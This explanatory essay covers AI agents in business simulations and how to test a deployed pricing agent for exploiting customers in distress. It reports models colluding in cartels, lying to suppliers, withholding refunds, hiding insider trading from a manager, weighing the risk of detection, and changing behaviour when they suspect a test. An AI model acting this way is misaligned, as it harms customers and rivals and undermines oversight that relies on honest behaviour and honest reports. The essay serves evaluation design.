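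In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can trade with each other, but each has its own score. A model that runs out of stock loses sales until it finds more, so this version can produce something like distress.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 took advantage when GPT-5.2, trading under the name Owen, ran out of stock. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus reasoned, "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!" and sold Owen goods at markups of 22–75%. The sale is a single episode, whereas Opus's average balance in the solo version came from five runs, according to Futurism.

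It isn't clear that the prices were excessive. If 75% was the markup over cost, it wasn't far above the pump seller's ordinary markup of 50%. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) instead describes a 75% increase in Opus's price for Kit Kats when a rival ran short. That is far more than a 10% cap would allow, but less than the 90% in the German test. To know whether Owen's shortage raised the price, a tester would have to send Opus the same request from a rival with plenty of stock. Opus had also given the details of bad suppliers to competitors who asked for help. If Owen was one of those competitors, Opus may have helped to cause the shortage.

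Opus 4.8 behaved better in May but earned less. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in other recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often, and threatened a price war against rivals that undercut the agreed price. It also made basic mistakes, so its low earnings don't show that honesty reduces profit. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, and it often left its machine mostly empty. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high, which may be partly due to its honesty, since earlier models had lied to get discounts.

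In June, Claude Fable 5 planned a scheme similar to the one with the property manager's pumps. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes its idea of turning a competitor into a wholesale customer and "locking him into a dependent relationship". It could then have dictated the competitor's prices. Fable 5 also started every cartel in its five Arena games. In the company's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to form cartels.

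In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. TechFeed gives their balances as about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs tested newer models in six solo runs each and four Arena games together. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, once telling a new one that it had paid its old distributor about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. The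 most profitable model was GPT-6 Astra, which averaged $15,515 in solo runs and never lied.

### Which legal tests these acts would fail

The models dealt mostly with simulated businesses, so it makes sense to judge them as one firm dealing with another. Only the sale to Owen clearly took advantage of an existing shortage.

| Act | Was the other side in distress? | Did the model know or intend it? | Was there wrongful pressure? | Was the advantage excessive? |
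|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sells to Owen | Yes, if no supplier could deliver in time | Yes, its reasoning mentions the need | Probably not, unless it helped cause the shortage | Possibly above a 10% cap; below the German 90% line |
| Fable 5 plans to make a rival dependent | Not yet | Yes, it intended the dependence | Yes, if the plan was worthwhile only because it reduced the rival's alternatives | No price to judge |
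| Opus 4.8 threatens a price war | Unclear | It knew the threat could hurt | Doubtful as duress, but price-fixing is itself illegal | Its own drink prices rose about 34% in one cartel |
| Opus 5 ignores refund requests | Probably not | It knew customers were asking | It may have withheld money it owed, but it sought no new deal | Small sums per customer |
| Opus 5.5 invents old prices | No sign of it | It knew the figures were false | Deception, not duress | Unknown |

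A prohibition that covered only exploiting distress would miss the lies to suppliers, the ignored refunds and most of the cartels. The pump company needs separate rules against these, as it would for a human sales manager.

### Losing without noticing

Even a real customer may not notice a bad deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and a Claude agent that bought and sold personal belongings for them. The company ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees exchanged the goods sold in one all-Opus run, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

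For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were sizable given an average price of $20.05. A lab-grown ruby went for $65 when Opus sold it and $35 when Haiku did. The $65 price was 86% higher, just short of the German threshold, but several bidders had pushed it up.

The employees rated the deals almost equally fair whether Opus or Haiku had represented them. The ratings were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 was midway between unfair to one side and unfair to the other. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A pump company that waited for complaints would therefore miss many bad deals, so it should measure the terms directly.

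This was a test of weak representation, not distress, and the goods, such as a used plush dog, were rarely things people urgently need. But one employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy "down on his luck". The agent advertised for a bike as its last hope and said it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for about $75 for an old folding bike that needed repairs, and they settled on $65. In another run, with Haiku selling, the same buyer got the same bike for $38. The buyer's agent seems to have revealed something close to its reservation price, but we can't tell whether the hard-luck story mattered because the test didn't include a calm version of the same buyer.

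Telling seller agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the analysis accounted for their higher asking prices. A company therefore shouldn't assume that telling an agent to be kind will lower the prices it charges.

### Rules under pressure to earn

Business pressure can also lead a model to break a rule it has been given. In a 2023 experiment, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn gave GPT-4 a simulated job as a stock trader at a struggling firm and sent it an insider tip. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager.

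The vending models also considered their chances of punishment. In one run, TechRepublic reports, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. The models could complain to management, but every complaint got only the same automated reply. Before joining one cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it. Andon Labs thought that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it was usually because of the possible consequences. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had instead written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains.

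Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers pushed it to. Andon Labs speculates that its limits depend on how easily someone could detect the act, not on how much harm it would do. If so, the pump buyer would be at risk, because overcharging one caller on the phone is very hard to detect. A paired test should therefore also vary how closely anyone seems to be watching. In half of the calls, the testers could tell the agent in its instructions that a manager reviews every recording, and in the other half that the company keeps no recordings. If the agent charges flooded callers more only when told there are no recordings, it is avoiding detection instead of following the prohibition.

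### When the agent recognizes the test

An agent that recognizes a test may behave worse than it would with real customers, because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time", and Mowshowitz quotes Sam Bowman of Anthropic as saying that the model could tell it was in a game. Fable 5 reasoned that it could leave customers unpaid because they were "part of the simulation anyway". *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the models in the July games knew their rivals were AI models. Owen lost only simulated sales, so no person lost income. Opus 4.6 might treat a real family with a flooding basement more kindly.

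A model can also behave *better* because it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tempted models to take forbidden shortcuts in a task. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and covers only one kind of task.

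In Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested appeared to affect a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

Suspecting a test can also affect how well a model does business. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5.2 remembered the research paper about the vending benchmark and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came 12th. A model this suspicious might quote $450 to every test caller and still charge real flood victims $1,500.

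An agent that recognizes a test may behave better or worse than it would with real callers, so an auditor can't correct for the difference by assuming it always goes one way. To make a test harder to recognize, the company can start from recordings of real calls, change only the sentence about the flood and ask the agent for a new quote. It can also mix staged calls with real ones, as stores do with mystery shoppers. Neither method guarantees that the agent won't notice, so the company should compare the results with what real callers paid.

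Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* replaces simulated customers with real ones. AI models invent businesses and compete to make the most profit. One business prints same-day funeral programs for customers who may be grieving and have only hours to find a printer. An early version of the benchmark's page listed two sales and a loss of $503 for it. To find out whether the business exploits its customers, a tester would also need to know what it charges people who aren't in a hurry.
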